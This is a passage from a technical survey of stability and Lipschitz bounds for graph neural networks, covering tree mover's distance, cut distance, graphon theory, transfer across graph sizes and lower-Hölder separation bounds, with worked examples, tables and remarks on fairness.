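(c₁·n₁ + c₂·n₂ + ... + c_{L+1}·n_{L+1}) · ‖x − x′‖.

Here n₁, n₂, … are the numbers of nodes on each level of v's own tree, and c₁, c₂, … are the numbers from Pascal's triangle. The bound uses the node counts because v appears on a given level of other nodes' trees exactly as many times as there are nodes on that level of its own. Deleting v also removes the whole branch below each appearance, so the bound for a deleted node replaces ‖x − x′‖ with the distance between that branch and a blank tree. The bound for a deleted edge has the same form and adds up the effects at both endpoints. For the edge between the two hubs, it gives 4n + 8, slightly above the true 4n + 6, because it counts some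 branches twice.

The table compares edit distance with the tree mover's distance for two layers. Edit distance here counts each feature change by its size and every other edit as 1. All features start at 1, and each star has 1,000 leaves.

| Change | Edit distance | Tree mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Join two isolated nodes | 1 | 6 |
| Join the hubs of two stars | 1 | 4,006 |
| Delete a leaf of a star | 2 | 2,005 |
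| Delete the hub of a star | 1,001 | 1,005,001 |
| Raise a leaf's feature by 0.01 | 0.01 | 10.03 |
| Raise the hub's feature by 0.01 | 0.01 | 30.01 |

A user worried about errors in recorded data would probably call a feature error of 0.01 small wherever it occurs. Suppose a network with Lipschitz constant 1 gives an output 10 above the decision threshold. The theorem guarantees that the decision stays the same under any change with a tree mover's distance below 10. That covers a new edge between two isolated nodes, but not an error of 0.01 in the feature of one leaf. In the two-layer sum network, this error moves the output by 10.03, so the guarantee is not overly conservative here. The user couldn't tell from the Lipschitz constant of 1 that the network is this sensitive to the error.

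Guaranteeing how much an edit to the graph can change the output requires converting the edit into tree mover's distance, and the resulting bound again depends on degree. If no node has more than d neighbours and no feature vector is longer than B, the bound for one deleted edge totals 2·L·(1 + d)^(L−1)·B, the same as the limit on the effect of one edit under edit distance. The growth with degree and depth therefore remains, but in the distance instead of the Lipschitz constant.

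For some tasks, such as predicting how far an infection will spread, the tree mover's distance is closer than edit distance to what a user means by similarity. But its level weights come from the network's architecture, not from the task, so any agreement between the weights and the task needs its own justification.

### The experiments of 2022

Chuang and Jegelka first tested whether the distance reflects differences that matter for classification. They used it in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that can work from pairwise distances alone. On MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules, this classifier reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for a graph neural network with sum aggregation. The standard deviations were about 6 percentage points, so the difference is weak evidence of an advantage, but the distance clearly captured much of what determines the label. On NCI1, a larger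 set of molecules, the classifier reached 84.8%, compared with 86.4% for the best competing distance. These tests weighted every level by 0.5 instead of using the weights in the theorem.

They then trained networks of different depths on MUTAG and found that the tree mover's distance between random pairs of graphs correlated strongly with the difference in output. The Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman distance, an earlier method that averages features over neighbourhoods and matches the resulting node vectors, hardly correlated with the difference in output. Because a correlation describes typical pairs, it can miss a single extreme pair that determines the Lipschitz constant.

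The same caution applies to Chuang and Jegelka's plots of random perturbations, in which they deleted nodes, deleted edges or changed node attributes. The upper line in these plots stays above the observed changes in output and fairly close to them. They drew it by estimating the Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output difference to distance in a sample of graphs. Such an estimate can never exceed the true constant and may fall well below it, so the line isn't a guaranteed upper bound on the change in output.

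Their other experiments concern accuracy on data that differ from the training data. A theorem from 2018 bounds the error rate on new data by

error on the original data + 2·K·W₁ + λ.

K is the model's Lipschitz constant, and W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two datasets, with the tree mover's distance as the cost of matching two graphs. The number λ is the lowest combined error that a single model of the same kind can achieve on both datasets. Computing λ requires labels for the new data, but computing W₁ does not. A low W₁ is therefore reassuring only if one model can do well on both datasets.

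The PTC dataset records which chemicals cause cancer in male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats. Chuang and Jegelka trained three-layer networks on one group and tested them on the others. The loss of accuracy correlated with the tree mover's distance between the groups at r = 0.712, compared with r = 0.489 for the Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman distance. Both figures are uncertain because four groups give only twelve combinations of training and test data.

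To test a shift in graph size, they sorted the PROTEINS dataset by number of nodes and divided it into eight bins of 125 graphs. For networks trained on the largest graphs, the loss of accuracy on smaller graphs correlated closely with the tree mover's distance (r = 0.97). For networks trained on the smallest graphs, the correlation was 0.83. Each correlation was calculated from seven bins, and some correlation is expected because the distance sums costs over all nodes and so tends to grow with the difference in size.

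*Graph Representational Learning* (2025) uses a generalised tree mover's distance to derive further bounds on test error, assuming that the probability of each class is Lipschitz in the chosen distance. If breaking one bond changes a molecule's class, this assumption holds only with a large Lipschitz constant or a distance that assigns a large value to that change.

Unlike edit distance, the tree mover's distance can be computed exactly in polynomial time, by working up from depth 1, but it was still slow in practice. On the DD dataset, whose graphs have 284 nodes on average, one pair took 32 seconds, or 24 with three parallel processes, compared with 8 seconds for the Wasserstein Weisfeiler–Leman distance. At 32 seconds a pair, comparing 1,000 such graphs with one another would take about 185 days. For the molecules in NCI1, which have about 30 nodes each, a pair took a third of a second.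 Faster approximations of optimal transport exist, but Chuang and Jegelka used exact solutions throughout.

### Distances between nodes

The tree distance can also compare two nodes, in the same graph or in different ones. In 2025, Vasileiou and colleagues developed this into a distance for node prediction. They pad the two nodes' trees with zero-feature nodes until both have the same shape. They then match the trees' nodes, keeping parents and children together, so that the total difference between matched nodes is as small as possible, with each level weighted by the same numbers from Pascal's triangle. They prove that a sum network's outputs for two nodes differ by at most a constant times this distance, where the constant depends only on the network. In the one-layer example, the middle and end nodes of the path have outputs of 3 and 2, and their trees are 1 apart.

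The framework also covers predictions about pairs of nodes, such as whether two members of a social network will become friends. Some models for this task first label the nodes around the pair by their distances from the two nodes, and the trees then include those labels.

In experiments with two- and three-layer networks, differences in output again correlated with the distance, though not always linearly. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest estimating the Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio of output difference to distance that they observed. Like the estimate from 2022, this may be too low, because a pair outside the sample could have a larger ratio. They also derive a bound on the error for unseen nodes that doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but it can become arbitrarily large unless the number of neighbours is capped.

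### Distances for means and maxima

A sum network needs a distance that counts neighbours, but that distance can be far too large for other networks. Suppose one node has neighbours with features 1 and 3, and another has neighbours with features 1, 1, 1 and 3. The sums are 4 and 6, and the padded transport cost is 2. The means are 2 and 1.5, and a distance that compares proportions instead of totals is 0.25·2 = 0.5, because a quarter of the second collection must move from 1 to 3. The maxima are both 3, and the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any item in either collection to the nearest item in the other, is zero. In each case, the distance equals the change in the aggregated value.

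Chuang and Jegelka proposed a version of the distance for networks that take means in every layer and in the readout. It divides each transport cost by the number of matched items but still pads the smaller collection with blank trees. This can fail to bound the change in output when the collections have different sizes, because adding blank trees changes a mean, although it leaves a sum unchanged. For example, suppose one graph is a single edge whose nodes have feature 1, and a second graph contains the same edge plus a separate edge whose nodes have feature 0.01. A one-layer mean network outputs 2 for the first graph and (2 + 2 + 0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 1.01 for the second. Each tree of the extra edge is 0.02 from a blank tree, so the distance between the graphs is at most (0.02 + 0.02)/4 = 0.01. The outputs differ by 0.99, at least 99 times the distance. This ratio grows without limit as the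 small features approach zero, so no Lipschitz constant exists.

Wittig and colleagues instead use distances suited to each kind of aggregation. In 2026 they proved that networks with normalised sums, means, maxima or minima are Lipschitz on graphs of any size. The distances for maxima and minima are based on the Hausdorff distance, and they know of no earlier explicit guarantee for those two aggregations. If the features are bounded, then for any chosen distance there is a finite set of graphs such that every input is within that distance of at least one of them. This is impossible for plain sums.

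Their result covers PageRank and the Bellman–Ford algorithm when each runs for a fixed number of steps. PageRank scores a web page partly by averaging over its neighbours, and its steps are exactly a mean network. Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths by repeatedly taking the minimum over a node's neighbours, so its steps are a network with minimum aggregation. Both are therefore Lipschitz in the matching distance on graphs of any size.

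### Similar trees and similar people

The node-level bound has the form of the individual fairness condition. Because of its architecture, a sum network gives similar outputs for two people with similar trees, whatever the training data and even without a fairness objective. How similar the outputs must be depends on the constant. If three layers each have a constant of 10, the outputs can differ by up to 1,000 times the tree distance.

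Dwork and colleagues require that people who are similar for the task be treated similarly, and the bound guarantees this only if the tree distance is at most a fixed multiple of the task distance, so two people at task distance zero must have identical trees. Loan applicants with the same income and repayment history can have different friends, which can put their trees far apart. If gender is one of the features, even the roots of their trees can differ.

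Aggregation also affects who counts as similar, as the choice between walk counts and probabilities did for Ana, Ben and Carla. Suppose the three have the same features, and each friend's record is (1, 0) for a repaid loan or (0, 1) for a default. With sums and depth-2 trees, Ana is about 2.8 from Ben, whose friends have the opposite record, but 36 from Carla, who has 36 more friends than Ana and the same proportion who repaid. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for Ana and Ben than for Ana and Carla. With a distance that compares proportions, a one-layer mean network must treat Ana and Carla identically. The coding of the features matters too. If a single number recorded repayment as 1 and default as 0, a friend who defaulted would be the same as a blank tree at this depth, and a sum network couldn't distinguish that friend from no friend.

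Chuang and Jegelka make a different connection to fairness. If a model's training data come mostly from one demographic group, the distance from those data to another group's data could indicate that the model will be less accurate for that group. This group-level diagnosis would not show whether two particular people get similar treatment.

Like walk similarity, tree similarity is easier to defend as a basis for fairness when the connections themselves are the evidence, as in a search for money laundering. There is then a case for giving two accounts with nearly the same tree the same level of scrutiny, and the Lipschitz bound limits how much a graph neural network's outputs for them can differ.

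## Cut distance and graphs of unlimited size

The tree mover's distance gives sum networks one constant for graphs of every size, but only because the distance grows with the graphs. Cut distance counts edges as a share of all pairs of nodes. If all features are equal, the distance between two graphs is at most 1, however large they are. So if a network has a Lipschitz constant under cut distance, the limit on how much its outputs can differ doesn't grow with the size of the graphs.

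### Turning a graph into a function

To compare graphs of different sizes, one can draw each adjacency matrix on the unit square. Each of the n nodes gets an interval of length 1/n, and the function W(x, y) is 1 if x and y lie in the intervals of two adjacent nodes, and 0 otherwise. W is an example of a graphon, which is any symmetric function on the unit square with values between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3 stands for a 30% chance of an edge. Graphons can therefore represent both graphs and the limits of ever larger graphs.

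The cut norm of the difference between two graphons W and V is

‖W − V‖ = the largest value of |∫∫ (W − V)| over S × T,

where S and T range over all subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. It picks the two groups of nodes between which the numbers of edges differ most, as a share of all pairs. The cut distance is the smallest cut norm that one can reach by rearranging the points of one graphon's interval. This resembles the search over renumberings in edit distance, except that an alignment can match one node with parts of several others.

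The edge and the three-node path are an example. Each node of the edge takes up half the interval, and the path's middle node takes up a third. Aligning the middle node with part of the edge's first node leaves the rest of that first node, a sixth of the interval, unmatched. The two graphons differ only where one coordinate falls in that sixth. The edge's graphon is larger on an area of 2·(1/6·1/2) = 1/6 and smaller on an area of 2·(1/6·1/3) = 1/9. For any S and T, the difference integrated over S × T is therefore at most 1/6 in absolute value, so the cut distance is at most 1/6.

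Cut distance is a pseudometric. Replacing every node with the same number of copies leaves the graphon unchanged, so a single edge and a ring of four nodes are at distance zero.

Adding one edge to a graph of n nodes changes two squares of its graphon, each of area 1/n², so the cut distance between the original and new graphs is 2/n². No alignment can reduce this distance, because the graphons' total areas differ by the same amount. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the distance is 0.000002.

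If nodes have features, the distance adds a second term, the largest value of |∫_S (f − g)| over all subsets S of the interval, where f and g are the two graphs' features as functions on that interval. Both terms must use the same alignment.

Ron Levie introduced this combined distance in *A graphon-signal analysis of graph neural networks*. He objects to edit distance because it always keeps different graphs far apart, even when they have the same large-scale pattern. For example, if a separate coin toss decides each edge in two graphs of 1,000 nodes, the graphs typically differ in more than 200,000 edges, even after the best renumbering. But their cut distance is below 0.1, because both graphs contain about half of all possible edges between any two large groups of nodes.

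### One constant for normalised sums

One example is a one-layer normalised-sum network that adds each node's own feature and averages the node values as its readout. With all features equal to 1, both nodes of the edge get 1 + 1/2, so the output is 3/2. On the path, the ends get 1 + 1/3 and the middle gets 1 + 2/3, so the output is 13/9. The outputs differ by 1/18 and the distance is at most 1/6, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 1/3.

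It is also at most 1 for graphs of any size with these features. The output is always 1 plus the integral of W over the whole square. Taking the whole interval for both S and T shows that this integral can't change by more than the cut distance.

Levie extends this to networks with T layers of normalised sums. A message from u to v is a sum of K products, each of which multiplies a function of v's vector by a function of u's vector. These functions and the update functions must have Lipschitz constants below some number L and values of at most B at zero, and the features must have limited size. The theorem then gives a finite C such that, for any two graphs or graphons,

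‖difference between outputs‖ ≤ C · (‖f − g‖ + ‖W − V‖).

The outputs here are the final node vectors, again as functions on the interval. An averaging readout doesn't increase their distance.

The proof starts from the total that a group S of nodes receives in one layer, which is the integral of W(x, y)·f(y) over x in S and all y. If f is 1 on a set T and 0 elsewhere, replacing W by V changes this total by at most ‖W − V‖, by the definition of the cut norm. A function with values between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of such functions, so the same bound holds for it. Allowing negative values on both sides of the message multiplies the bound by at most 4. Applying this argument layer by layer gives the bound for the whole network.

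Levie describes C as exponential in the number of layers, which matches the detailed formulas if the messages are bounded. For example, assume​ that each message contains one product, the Lipschitz constants are at most 1, the message functions are no larger than 1 and there are no update functions. Three layers then multiply feature differences by at most 64 and graph differences by at most 84. Without a bound on the messages, the formulas give much faster growth because each message is a product. Vectors of size 10 can produce messages of size 100, which can produce messages of size 10,000 in the next layer.

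The theorem covers the example that ruled out a Lipschitz constant under edit distance, in which an attacker adds an edge between the hubs of two stars. If each star has n leaves, the graph has N = 2n + 2 nodes. The new edge moves the graph by 2/N² in cut distance and changes the output of a two-layer version of the example network by less than 6/N². The ratio of output change to cut distance is therefore below 3 for every n.

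A small bound can still allow large changes in the outputs for single nodes, because the cut norm adds up differences over an interval, and each of the n nodes takes up only 1/n of it. In a social network with a million members, a bound of 0.001 allows the scores of 1,000 members to change by 1 each. The theorem also compares whole graphs, so it doesn't limit how much a neural network's outputs can differ between two people in the same graph.

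### Why plain sums and means fail

Plain sums have no Lipschitz constant under cut distance. With all features equal to 1, the one-layer sum network gives each node of the edge the value 2 and each node of the four-node ring the value 3, although the cut distance between the two graphs is zero. On complete graphs, the network's node values also grow without limit as the graphs get larger, while the distances between the graphs never exceed 1.

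Averaging over neighbours prevents this growth but introduces a jump. Suppose edges join n nodes into n/2 separate pairs. The graphon of this graph equals 1 on an area of 1/n and 0 elsewhere, so its cut distance from n isolated nodes is 1/n. But each paired node has a neighbour mean of 1, while an isolated node has no neighbours to average and gets 0. The outputs therefore differ by 1 however small the distance is, so no Lipschitz constant can hold for all n. A graph convolutional network has the same jump because it also passes on the partner's full feature.

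The jump comes from dividing by the degree. A mean is a normalised sum divided by the share of all nodes that are neighbours, and when that share is near zero, the division magnifies small differences. If every node is adjacent to at least a share c of all nodes, the Lipschitz constant is finite again but grows in proportion to 1/c. Wittig and colleagues proved that mean networks are Lipschitz in a distance that compares proportions of neighbours, so these networks are not unstable in general.

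### What compactness adds

Levie also proves that the space of graphons with bounded features is compact under cut distance. So for any tolerance ε, there is a finite list of graphons such that every graph, whatever its size, lies within ε of one of them. The tree mover's distance lacks this property because complete graphs of different sizes are all far from one another.

The proof uses a version of Szemerédi's regularity lemma. By this lemma, every graph looks, up to an error of ε, like a random sample from a model that sorts nodes into blocks and fixes the probability of an edge between each pair of blocks. The number of blocks depends only on ε. Rounding the features and the edge probabilities leaves finitely many models.

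Such a list could in principle certify a network on an infinite domain, even though exact verification on graphs of unlimited size can be undecidable. If a K-Lipschitz network's output is more than K·ε above a threshold for every graphon on the list, it is above the threshold for every graph. In practice, the list is far too long, since Levie's formula gives a length of more than 2 to the power 2⁴⁰⁰ for ε = 0.1.

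On a compact space, continuity guarantees that for every tolerance on the output, some tolerance on the input works everywhere, but it doesn't guarantee a Lipschitz condition. For example, the square root of a graph's edge density, where the density is the integral of its graphon, is continuous under cut distance but not Lipschitz. A graph with n nodes and a single edge is at cut distance 2/n² from the empty graph, but the square roots of their densities differ by √2/n. The ratio of these differences is n/√2, or about 707 for 1,000 nodes, and it grows without limit as n increases.

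Levie applies the theorem to sampling, which is common with very large graphs. If one draws k nodes at random and keeps the edges among them, the expected cut distance between the sample and the original is below 15/√(log k) for large k. The cut distance between graphs with equal features is at most 1, so for them this bound is informative only for samples of more than 10⁶⁷ nodes. Levie names these slow rates as the main limitation of the theory.

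Stronger assumptions give a faster rate. In *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models meant for reuse on many kinds of graphs and assume that the underlying graphon is itself Lipschitz in x and y. The sampling error, measured with an operator norm instead of the cut norm, then shrinks roughly like 1/√n. They bound the gap between a model's outputs on two graphs by the sampling error of each graph plus the mismatch between the two underlying graphons. Larger samples reduce the sampling errors but not the mismatch. Levie considers smoothness an unnatural assumption that holds for only a small part of the space of graphons.

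### Limit distances built from trees

Cut distance separates some graphs that no message-passing network can tell apart, such as the two triangles and the six-node ring. A small cut distance guarantees similar outputs, but two graphs can get similar outputs from every network without being close in cut distance.

*Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Böker, Levie and colleagues, 2023) closes this gap for graphs without features. One of the distances it studies, the tree distance, is never larger than the cut distance because it allows looser alignments. An alignment can spread each point of one graphon over many points of the other, instead of sending it to a single point. For example, an alignment can spread every node of the ring evenly over all six nodes of the triangles. Because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, this leaves no difference between them, and the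 tree distance is zero.

They prove that two graphons are close in the tree distance exactly when all normalised-sum networks, up to a certain depth and Lipschitz constant, give them similar outputs. Both conditions are also equivalent to the graphons containing small trees at similar densities, which extends the exact rule about tree counts and the Weisfeiler–Leman test to degrees of similarity. The required closeness doesn't depend on the number of nodes. But the theorem only establishes that for every tolerance on one side a suitable tolerance exists on the other, so it doesn't give a Lipschitz constant.

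Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2024) add node features in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*. They turn the computation trees of the tree mover's distance into distributions, in which each neighbour has a weight of 1/n. The distance between two nodes is the difference between their features plus the optimal transport distance between their neighbourhood distributions, computed level by level. If one neighbourhood has more total weight, the distance also adds the excess. A final transport step matches the nodes of the two graphs.

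For one layer, the distance between the edge and the path is exactly 1/6. Each node of the edge has a neighbourhood of weight 1/2, while the path's nodes have weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so any two matched nodes differ by 1/6. The distance between the two triangles and the ring is zero.

Rauchwerger and colleagues prove that the space is compact and that normalised-sum networks are Lipschitz on it, both for whole graphs and for single nodes. The constant must depend on the biases of the network's functions, although the researchers state that it depends only on the depth and the functions' Lipschitz constants. If the network first adds 10 to every feature, those Lipschitz constants stay the same, but the output difference between the edge and the path becomes 11 times as large.

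Their converse takes the same weaker form as the theorem by Böker and colleagues. If all networks of a suitable depth and Lipschitz constant give two graphs nearly the same output, the graphs are close, but no fixed ratio relates the distance between the graphs to the distance between their outputs. The result also depends on all these networks together, so a single trained network can still give the same output for graphs that are far apart.

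The time needed to compute the distance grows like N⁵·log N for graphs of N nodes, and N⁵ is already 10¹⁵ for 1,000 nodes. Rauchwerger and colleagues tested the distance on a sequence of 50 random graphs of 30 nodes, in which two communities gradually merged into one. The distance from the final graph correlated strongly with the difference in output for untrained networks. As in the tests of the tree mover's distance, such a correlation doesn't determine the largest ratio of output difference to distance.

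### Sparse graphs look empty

Dividing by the number of nodes works well only for dense graphs, where a typical node is adjacent to a large share of the others. Most social networks are sparse. If a million people have at most 100 friends each, the graphon covers an area of at most 0.0001, so the network is within 0.0001 of the empty graph. Two such networks with equal features are therefore at most 0.0002 apart, whatever their pattern of friendships.

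The Lipschitz condition then holds because the model hardly uses the edges. The loan applicants Ana, Ben and Carla show how this affects fairness. In a network of a million people, the one-layer limit distances between them are a millionth of their depth-2 tree distances. A normalised-sum network with a moderate Lipschitz constant must therefore treat all three almost identically, even if there are good reasons for the task to take their contacts into account.

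*A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (Amran, Gilat and Levie, 2026) proposes a single theory for sparse and dense graphs. It treats a graph as an operator that takes one number per node and returns an aggregated number for each node. Two operators are close if they act similarly, even if their graphs have different numbers of nodes.

The action metric measures the distance between two graphs by comparing their k-profiles. To build a graph's k-profile, one picks k functions that each assign every node a number between −1 and 1, and applies the operator to each function. The original numbers, the aggregated numbers and the features then have a joint distribution over the nodes. The k-profile is the set of all joint distributions that different choices of functions can produce. Two k-profiles are close if every distribution in either one has a close counterpart in the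 other. The metric adds up the distances between k-profiles for all k, with weights that halve each time k increases by one.

The graph of n/2 separate pairs is no longer close to the empty graph under this metric. With plain sums, its operator swaps the values of the two nodes in each pair. If every node starts with 1, the operator returns 1 everywhere, while the operator of the empty graph returns 0. This difference doesn't shrink as n grows.

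Amran and colleagues prove that message-passing networks are Lipschitz in the action metric, with one constant for graphs of all sizes, if no row of the aggregation matrix sums to more than a fixed number r. Normalised sums satisfy this condition with r = 1. For plain sums, the row total is the node's degree, so the condition caps the number of neighbours at r. The matrix of a graph convolutional network can also violate the condition. In a star with 100 leaves, the hub's row contains 100 entries of 0.1 and sums to 10, although the matrix's spectral norm is 1. The row sum grows with the number of leaves.

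The action metric again separates graphs that the networks cannot distinguish. Amran and colleagues therefore return to the distance of Rauchwerger and colleagues and prove a weaker property for it. For every tolerance on the output, there is a single tolerance on the input that works for all networks whose functions share a Lipschitz bound, but the two tolerances need not be proportional. They acknowledge that profiles are unsuitable for computation, and they have no estimate of how many graphs are needed to cover the space.

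### Copying every node

Engineers often train a network on small graphs and then use it on large ones. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Transferring Transferability* that this kind of transfer is equivalent to continuity in a limit space. Defining that space requires a rule for when a small and a large input count as the same object. For graphs, they choose duplication, which treats two graphs as the same if replacing every node of the smaller one with the same number of copies produces the larger one. For example, a single edge and the four-node ring count as the same graph.

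A model transfers if it is compatible, meaning it gives the same output for the small graph and its duplicated version, and continuous in a distance that assigns zero to such pairs. If it is also Lipschitz with the same constant at every size, its outputs on two samples from one limit object differ by at most a constant times the sum of the samples' distances from that limit.

Levin and colleagues show that both conditions matter by running untrained networks on two sequences of growing graphs. In one, every pair of nodes has an edge of weight 1/2, and in the other, each pair has an edge with probability 1/2. Both sequences represent the constant graphon 1/2. On the weighted graphs, the compatible models gave the same output at every size, while an incompatible model's output changed with size. On the random graphs, the continuous models converged to that same output, while a compatible but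 discontinuous model didn't.

Transfer doesn't guarantee accuracy. In another experiment, they trained networks on small weighted graphs to estimate how many triangles pass through each node, taking the edge weights and features into account. They then tested the networks on larger graphs. A message-passing network provably transfers, but it performed poorly because it can't express this function. A more expressive network that they designed to be continuous did best on large graphs.

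Which inputs a model should treat as the same also depends on the task. Adding zeros to a set of numbers doesn't change its sum, and duplicating every element doesn't change its mean. Levin and colleagues found that a model based on means did best at estimating a statistic of the distribution a sample was drawn from, and that a model based on maxima did best at finding the largest distance of any point from the origin.

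### Merging nodes that belong together

Chemists and physicists often shrink a graph by merging nodes and treat the result as equivalent to the original. Koke, Shen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* that common networks are not continuous under this kind of equivalence. They used QM7, a dataset of small organic molecules. The weight of each edge is the product of two atoms' charges divided by the distance between them. They made a coarse version by merging each heavy atom, such as carbon, with the hydrogen atoms around it.

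The table shows the average error in predicted energy, in kilocalories per mole, for networks trained on one version and tested on the same version or the other. GIN is a network that uses plain sums, and the last row shows one of Koke and colleagues' repaired networks.

| Network | Full to full | Full to merged | Merged to merged | Merged to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 63.6 | 136.7 | 63.6 | 138.1 |
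| GIN | 17 | 658.4 | 38.3 | 1,835.4 |
| Repaired network | 15.9 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

To show that this is a failure of continuity, Koke and colleagues gradually moved the hydrogen atoms towards their heavy atoms. As the atoms get closer, the weights of the bonds between them grow without limit, and the molecule approaches its merged version. But the standard networks' representations didn't approach that of the merged graph.

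A chain of four atoms shows why. Two carbon atoms share an edge of weight 1, and each is joined to one hydrogen atom by an edge of weight ω. Each carbon atom has a weighted degree of 1 + ω, so a graph convolutional network without its usual self-loops gives the edge between them the weight 1/(1 + ω). This weight is 0.01 at ω = 99 and approaches 0 as ω grows, so in the limit the two halves stop exchanging information. Merging each hydrogen atom with its carbon atom leaves two nodes joined by one edge, which the network gives the weight 1.

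Heat flow through the graph does converge. If one half of the chain starts warmer than the other, the difference eventually decays at a rate of about 0.995 for ω = 99. The rate is 1 in the merged graph if each merged node counts as two atoms. The repair therefore replaces the adjacency matrix with weighted combinations of the matrices e^(−tL), which describe how heat spreads in time t. L is the graph Laplacian, the matrix of degrees minus the adjacency matrix, adjusted for the nodes' masses.

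Koke and colleagues prove that the repaired network's outputs for the two versions differ by at most a constant times a weighted total of the differences in heat flow. For two graphs on the same nodes, this is a Lipschitz condition with that total as the distance between inputs. The constant depends on the learned weights, so training can still make it large.

This result doesn't contradict the theorems of Levie or Levin and colleagues, because those theorems assume a different notion of when graphs are the same. Duplication adds no edges among the copies of a node, while merging applies to nodes with strong connections to one another. Replacing each endpoint of a single edge with a large group of nodes, and connecting every pair of nodes, gives a graph with density close to 1. Merging each group restores the edge, but the edge has density 1/2, so the two graphs are about 1/2 apart in cut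 distance.

Continuity under merging also affects fairness. In the limit, heat flow gives every member of a tightly connected group the group's average. If a lender's graph assigns very large weights to ties within a household, a repaired network gives the household's members nearly the same score even if their incomes differ widely. Whether that is fair depends on whether the decision should be made per household or per person.

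## Networks that must also keep different graphs apart

The Lipschitz condition sets a maximum distance between two outputs but no minimum. A network that gives every graph the same output therefore satisfies the condition with a constant of 0, even though it is useless. Adding a lower bound sets a minimum distance between outputs.

### Lower bounds and distortion

A function f is lower-Lipschitz if some number c > 0 satisfies

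D(f(x), f(y)) ≥ c · d(x, y) for all allowed x and y.

If f also satisfies the usual upper bound with a constant C, it is bi-Lipschitz, and the ratio C/c is its distortion. Multiplying all outputs by 10 multiplies both constants by 10 but leaves the distortion unchanged, so distortion measures how unevenly the network stretches distances.

A bound on distortion gives a robustness guarantee. Suppose known graphs from different classes are at least 1 apart, and a classifier gives each new graph the class of the known graph with the nearest representation. If a new graph is within ε of a known graph, their representations are within Cε of each other. The new graph is also at least 1 − ε from every known graph of another class, so its representation is at least c(1 − ε) from theirs. The classifier is therefore right whenever Cε < c(1 − ε), or equivalently ε < 1/(1 + C/c). With a distortion of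 9, this radius is 0.1. The upper constant alone gives no such radius, because the classes could be arbitrarily close together in the output.

Many networks satisfy only a weaker condition, a lower-Hölder bound with an exponent α above 1:

D(f(x), f(y)) ≥ c · d(x, y)^α.

When two inputs are close together, a higher exponent α guarantees much less separation between their outputs. With c = 1, inputs 0.01 apart have outputs at least 0.01 apart if α = 1, but the minimum is only 0.0001 if α = 2.

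A lower bound also requires an input distance that is zero for every pair of graphs the network can't separate. No message-passing network can be lower-Lipschitz under edit distance, for example, because all of them give the same output for the two triangles and the six-node ring, whose edit distance is positive. The tree mover's distance meets the requirement if no node has an all-zero feature vector.

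### A difference that sums can hide

In *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, Davidson and Dym (2024) use a small example to show how aggregation can shrink differences. One node's neighbours have features −ε and ε, and another's have features −2ε and 2ε. The transport distance between the two collections is 2ε. The network computes ReLU(x − b) for each neighbour's feature x, where b is a random threshold, and sums the results.

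If b is above 2ε, every term is zero in both sums. If b is below −2ε, ReLU leaves every term unchanged and both sums equal −2b. The sums differ only when b lies between −2ε and 2ε, and then by at most ε. If b is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the network has a 98% chance of giving both nodes exactly the same value.

Any single ReLU sum fails to separate some pairs in this way, so it has no lower bound in the ordinary sense. Davidson and Dym therefore average over the random weights. They call a network lower-Hölder in expectation if, for every pair of inputs, the root-mean-square difference between the outputs is at least c·d(x, y)^α. This allows different weights to separate different pairs, whereas an ordinary lower bound requires one fixed network to separate them all. The average describes a single network better when that network uses many thresholds. With 100 independent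 thresholds, the chance that at least one separates the pair in the example rises from 2% to 87%.

The root-mean-square difference in the example is about 1.15·ε^1.5. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 divides the input distance by 100 but the typical output difference by 1,000. Davidson and Dym prove that 1.5 is the best possible exponent for a single ReLU sum, and that the sum achieves it if its thresholds cover the range of the features.

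Smooth functions such as the sigmoid do worse, although a sum of smooth functions can separate every pair in principle. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short interval, and the linear parts cancel because both collections have the same total, leaving a difference proportional to ε². The difference shrinks even faster when the collections agree in more than their totals. For example, 0, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 6 have equal sums and equal sums of squares, so when both are multiplied by ε, their smooth sums differ only in proportion to ε³. For collections of up to n numbers, the worst-case exponent is at least n.

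Sorting avoids the cancellation. Davidson and Dym's sorting network projects the neighbours' vectors onto a random direction, sorts the resulting numbers and multiplies the sorted list by random weights. The sorted lists (−ε, ε) and (−2ε, 2ε) differ by ε in each position, so the typical output difference is proportional to ε and the exponent is 1.

### What depth does to the gap

In a network with K layers, the exponent in expectation is at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 for ReLU sums and at least 2^(K+1) for smooth sums, but stays at 1 with sorting. The table shows the resulting order of magnitude of the output difference for the worst pairs at an input distance of 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

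| Layers | ReLU sums | Smooth sums | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (readout only) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.1 |

Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic cannot represent a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ between numbers near 1, so a network that separates two graphs in theory can still give them the same output on a computer.

Davidson and Dym prove these limits with pairs of trees that repeat the cancellation at every level. In the one-layer case, each tree has a root with two children, and each child has four leaves. In one tree, the first child has leaves ε, ε, −ε, −ε and the second has 2ε, 2ε, −2ε, −2ε. In the other tree, both children have leaves ε, −ε, 2ε, −2ε. A smooth layer gives the children values that differ by about ε² but have the same sum in both trees. The same cancellation then happens at the readout with ε² in place of ε,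 so the difference between the trees' outputs shrinks to about ε⁴.

ReLU sums fail differently. Their outputs differ only if the K layers and the readout all have thresholds in a narrow interval, which happens with a probability proportional to ε^(K+1). The difference is then proportional to ε. The root-mean-square difference is therefore proportional to the square root of ε^(K+1)·ε², which is ε^(1 + (K+1)/2).

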